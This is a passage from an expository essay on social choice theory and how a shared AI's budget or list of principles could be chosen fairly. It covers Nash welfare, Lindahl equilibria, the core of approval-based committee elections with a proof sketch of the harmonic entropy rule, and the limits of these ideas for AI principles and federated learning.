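$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)} \le 1.$$

Suppose 30% of the people could spend 30% of the budget in a way they all preferred to $x$. If the AI spent the whole budget in the same proportions, each of their utilities would be more than 10/3 times what it is at $x$. Even if everyone else had zero utility, the average ratio would then exceed 1, which contradicts the inequality.

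This argument assumes that utility grows in proportion to spending and that no project has a funding cap. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) explains that, under these assumptions, the allocations that maximise Nash welfare are exactly the Lindahl equilibria, in which everyone faces personal prices and wants the same spending plan.

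The core is larger when people have something in common. Suppose there is also a project C, and everyone gets 0.8 from each unit spent on it. Maximising Nash welfare puts all 100 units into C, which gives everybody 80. The AI could also spend 62.5 on A and 37.5 on C, which gives the majority 92.5 and the minority 30. Or it could spend 12.5 on B and 87.5 on C, which gives the majority 70 and the minority 82.5. All three allocations are in the core, however many people there are.

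An AI could find the Nash allocation without knowing everybody's utilities. In each round, people divide their own share of the budget between projects in proportion to how much each project benefited them in the previous round. If the AI starts with a third of the budget on each project, spending on C rises to 44 units after one round and 54 after two, and eventually approaches 100. Kroer and Peters prove that the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

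People can also control unequal budgets, in which case each person's utility counts in proportion to their budget. If Clara controlled 9 units, Dan controlled 1 and they wanted different projects, Clara's project would get 9 units. Nash welfare favours equality here only because everyone starts with an equal share.

### When a project can absorb only so much

Maximising Nash welfare can give an unstable result if projects have spending limits. In an example from Kroer and Peters, three people control 2 units each. The first two both like a project that can use at most 3 units, and each also likes a project that nobody else does. The third person likes only a fourth project. The product of utilities is largest with 3 units on the shared project and 3 on the third person's, which gives everyone a utility of 3. But the first two control 4 units, so without the third person they could put 3 into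 the shared project and half a unit into each of their own projects, for a utility of 3.5 each.

Maximising the product of utilities fails here because it gives the third person 3 units when they control only 2. In the Lindahl equilibrium the third person gets 2, and the first two get the 3.5 they could secure by themselves. Computing this equilibrium efficiently when projects have limits was a known open problem from 2016 until Kroer and Peters solved it. The Nash allocation still gives some stability in such cases, since no coalition can more than double every member's utility by leaving.

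### Electing a committee

Much of an AI's target can't be divided like a budget, because a principle is either in it or not. The closest model in voting theory is the election of a committee with *k* seats. Each of *n* voters approves as many candidates as they like, and wants as many of them as possible on the committee. A coalition $S$ blocks a committee $W$ if there is a set of candidates $T$ such that

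$$\frac{|T|}{k} \le \frac{|S|}{n}$$

and every member of $S$ approves more candidates in $T$ than in $W$. If 40% of voters approve only the same long list of candidates, for example, a committee in the core must give them about 40% of the seats.

*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) gives an example with six voters, five candidates and three seats. The first voter approves candidates 1, 2 and 3. Two voters approve 2 and 4, two approve 2 and 5, and the last approves 4 and 5. The committee of 1, 3 and 5 isn't stable because the four voters who approve 2 and 4 or 2 and 5 are two-thirds of the electorate, so they can claim two seats, and they would all prefer 2 and 5. The committee of 2, 4 and 5 is stable. Five of the voters get every candidate they approve, and the first voter, who would like more, controls only half a seat.

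If a billion people cast each of the six ballots, the same committees are in the core, because its definition involves only shares of the electorate. Copying an exchange economy shrank its core because a larger coalition could gain by leaving out one B, who took out more than they put in. Here, another supporter adds to the coalition's claim on seats and takes nothing away from the other members. A coalition therefore does best to include everybody who prefers its alternative, and copying doesn't change their share of the electorate. Premise 3, that large numbers leave only market-like outcomes, therefore fails for this kind of core.

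### Proof that a stable committee always exists

Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and colleagues proposed this core for committees in 2016, and for a decade nobody knew whether every election had a stable committee. Every known voting rule sometimes chose an unstable committee. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that a stable committee exists if there are at most eight seats. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, proved it for electorates that cast at most seven different ballots. The same three researchers settled the question in September 2026 with *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, which proved that every approval election has a committee in the core.

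Their proof imagines that each voter has 1 unit of money, so that a seat costs $n/k$. Voters pay something to the winners they approve and keep the rest in reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

- No voter pays any winner more than that voter keeps in reserve.
- No winner receives more than the price of a seat.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than the price of a seat in reserve between them.

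To see why, suppose that every member of a coalition $S$ prefers the candidates in $T$. We charge each member their old payment for every candidate they approve in $T$ who is already on the committee, and their whole reserve for every new one. Since members approve more of $T$ than of the committee, each gains a new candidate for every winner they lose, plus at least one extra. By the first condition, the new candidates cost them at least as much as the lost ones did, and the extra one costs them their reserve. So each member is charged at least 1, and the coalition is charged at least $|S|$ in total. But no candidate in $T$ collects more than the price of a seat, and the new ones collect less, so the coalition's money is less than the cost of $T$.

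*Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, almost achieves this. It counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and picks the committee with the highest total over all voters. Since $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1u$ grows like the logarithm of $u$, the rule roughly maximizes Nash welfare for committees, and it can fail for a similar reason.

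Suppose three equal blocs of voters elect 18 people. The first two blocs approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one candidate that no other bloc approves. The third bloc approves eight others. Thiele's rule elects the ten shared candidates and all eight of the third bloc's, although a third of the voters can claim only six seats. Together, the first two blocs can claim twelve seats, and they would fill them with the ten shared candidates and their two separate ones.

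If each bloc has 1 unit, a seat costs ⅙. The problem is that the first two blocs can pay at most 10/6 of their 2 units for the shared candidates, so at least one has ⅙ or more left, enough for its own candidate. All the conditions hold if the committee instead has the first two blocs' twelve candidates and six of the third bloc's. Each of the first two blocs then pays 1/12 to each of its eleven winners and keeps 1/12. The third bloc pays 1/7 to each of its six and keeps 1/7, less than the ⅙ a seat costs.

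### The harmonic entropy rule

Becker and colleagues choose the committee and the payments together. Subject to the first two conditions, their *harmonic entropy rule* maximises a score that rises as voters spread their money more evenly over their reserve and the winners they approve. A voter who spreads it equally gets the same score as under Thiele's rule. For example, a voter who approves two winners scores 1.5 by keeping a third and paying each winner a third, but about 1.30 by keeping a half and paying one winner a third and the other a sixth.

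Suppose a voter pays for a new winner by taking money from their largest amounts, including the reserve, until those amounts and the new payment are equal. The score then rises by exactly what the voter had in reserve.

Suppose the committee with the highest score broke the third condition, so that the supporters of some losing candidate had at least $n/k$ in reserve. Adding that candidate would raise the score by at least $n/k$ and bring the committee to $k+1$ members. Voters have only $n$ units in total, so some member would receive at most $n/(k+1)$. Becker and colleagues show that removing this member lowers the score by at most that amount. The swap would therefore raise the score, which is impossible because it was already the highest.

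The argument also gives an efficient algorithm, because it applies to any committee that no single swap improves by much. One can start with any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score enough. The number of swaps depends on the number of seats but not on the number of voters, and is at most about 3,000 for 20 seats. Finding the highest-scoring committee is computationally hard, but the argument doesn't require it. Checking whether a committee is in the core can also be very hard, but a list of suitable payments would let anyone check it quickly. A project that chose an AI's principles this way could publish the payments as evidence that its choice is in the core.

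The theorem remains true under a stricter test, in which a coalition needs only slightly more than $n/(k+1)$ voters per seat. This implies that, for any number of candidates, every electorate has a committee that every coalition falls short of blocking by at least $1/(k(k+1))$ of the voters. Berker and colleagues had found this for up to seven candidates. For 20 seats the margin is 0.24%, so there is always a committee that would stay in the core if any 0.2% of voters changed their ballots.

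OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in what Becker and colleagues describe as a lengthy interactive session. The researchers were looking for an approximately stable committee, and the model first reached an approximation factor of about 2.065. They kept asking for better bounds and different approaches until it found the entropy idea. They also suggested aiming for a stronger property than the core, rewrote the proof for human readers and connected it to earlier work. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the existence theorem.

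Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Peters told Epoch AI that he doubted the team would have found the proof without the model, and that the model did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt. Epoch AI had posed the problem as finding an election with no stable committee, but the theorem shows that no such election exists.

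### When voters care more about some candidates than others

The theorem covers only approval ballots, where a voter values every approved candidate equally. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) gives an example with an empty core, in which six voters elect three of six candidates and each voter values some candidates more than others. The first voter likes candidate 1 best and 2 second, the next likes 2 best and 3 second, and the third likes 3 best and 1 second. These three voters place no value on any other candidate. The other three voters have the same cycle of preferences over candidates 4, 5 and 6.

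One of the two groups gets at most one seat. If it is the first group and the seat goes to candidate 1, its second and third voters both prefer candidate 3. They are a third of the electorate, so they can claim a seat and block. The same happens with any other choice. With approval ballots, the third voter would have no complaint, because they would value candidates 1 and 3 equally.

There may also be no stable outcome when projects differ in cost. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) considers this case, with voters whose satisfaction depends on the cost of the projects they approve.

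But some outcome always comes close to being in the core. Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, extends the harmonic entropy rule to projects with different costs and voters who value them differently, on a scale where no project is worth more than 1 to anyone. He proves that whatever alternative a coalition can afford, at least one member would gain less than 1 from it. In the example with the cycles, if a voter's favourite is worth 1 and their second choice ½, the two voters who block gain only ½ each. The shortfall is less than the value of one item that a person cares about as much as possible, which is small when the list is long.

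If people can rank whole outcomes in any order, the guarantees are weaker. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, prove that some outcome is stable if a coalition needs 6.24 times as many people to block it as its proportional share would require. The previous best factor was 32, and earlier work had shown that no factor below 2 is always possible. With a factor of 2, a lottery over outcomes can protect each person with a probability of at least 63%, and with a factor of 4 the probability rises to 95%.

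### A list of principles as a committee

Suppose designers want to give an AI 20 principles, and everyone on Earth says which candidate principles they approve. A stable list always exists. Any 5% of humanity (400 million people) who agree on a principle can claim a place for it, whether they are rich or poor. This protects minorities much better than the option to leave a shared AI did, because small groups lost so much by leaving that they would accept almost anything.

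But this protection depends on the voting rule. If 400 million people actually left, they would have to run their own AI and could not take one of the shared AI's 20 places with them. Like Roemer's withdrawals, the coalition's claim is hypothetical. Designers can use this core to judge whether a group has a fair complaint, but not to predict whether the group will leave.

The committee model also leaves out harm. It assumes a voter loses nothing when the committee includes someone they disapprove of, but a principle that some people approve may horrify others. In a parliament, the other members can outvote one extreme member, while a principle applies to everyone once it is on the list. A 5% bloc could claim a place for a rule that the AI should promote the bloc's religion to everyone else. The replacements for the core that Cookson and colleagues proposed for harmful decisions might suit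 some principles better.

Principles also conflict and overlap in ways that candidates in the model don't. If somebody submits one popular principle in five slightly different wordings, the people who approve it might get all five. In the model, this would count as five wins, although they gained only one idea. A person may also care far more about what an AI does with weapons than about how polite it is, and when people value candidates unequally, the core can be empty.

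Choosing a single policy is a more basic problem. With only one seat, a coalition must include the entire electorate to claim it, so an option is stable as long as at least one person approves it. If the choice is how much risk an AI takes with everyone's future, the proportional-share core would allow any level of risk that a single person approved. A long list of decisions protects people because a group that loses on one item can win on another, but those wins can't make up for losing on an item that matters more than all the rest.

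Song and Nguyen's model avoids some of these problems because people rank entire texts, and each text uses budget equal to its length. Suppose the AI's rules are 10,000 words long. Ideally, no tenth of the population would all prefer the same text of up to 1,000 words to the rules. The factor of 6.24 guarantees this only for texts of fewer than about 160 words. The model also assumes that any two texts can be combined into one that nobody likes less than either, which isn't true of two contradictory moral codes.

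### Training one model on many people's data

Some coalitions could actually leave and take their contributions with them. In *federated learning*, data owners such as hospitals train one model together without sharing their data. Berker and colleagues point out that if a group of owners could use its own resources to train a model that every member preferred, the group would stop contributing. In 2022 Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and colleagues used the core to define a fair model in this setting, and proved that maximising Nash welfare gives a stable model whenever utilities are concave.

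This is consistent with the example of the project with a spending limit, where maximising Nash welfare was unstable. Kroer and Peters explain that Chaudhury and colleagues used a much weaker core. A coalition can choose any alternative available to the whole group, but its members' utilities are multiplied by the coalition's share of the people. In the example, the first two people could use all 6 units to get a utility of 4.5 each. They are two-thirds of the group, so this counts as 3, which is no better than what they have.

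The weaker definition makes a large difference for small groups. Suppose ten out of a hundred hospitals treat an unusual disease on which the shared model scores 0.5, but could train a model on their own data that scores 0.9. Under the weaker definition, their alternative counts as 0.09, so the shared model is stable even though the ten hospitals would do better to leave.
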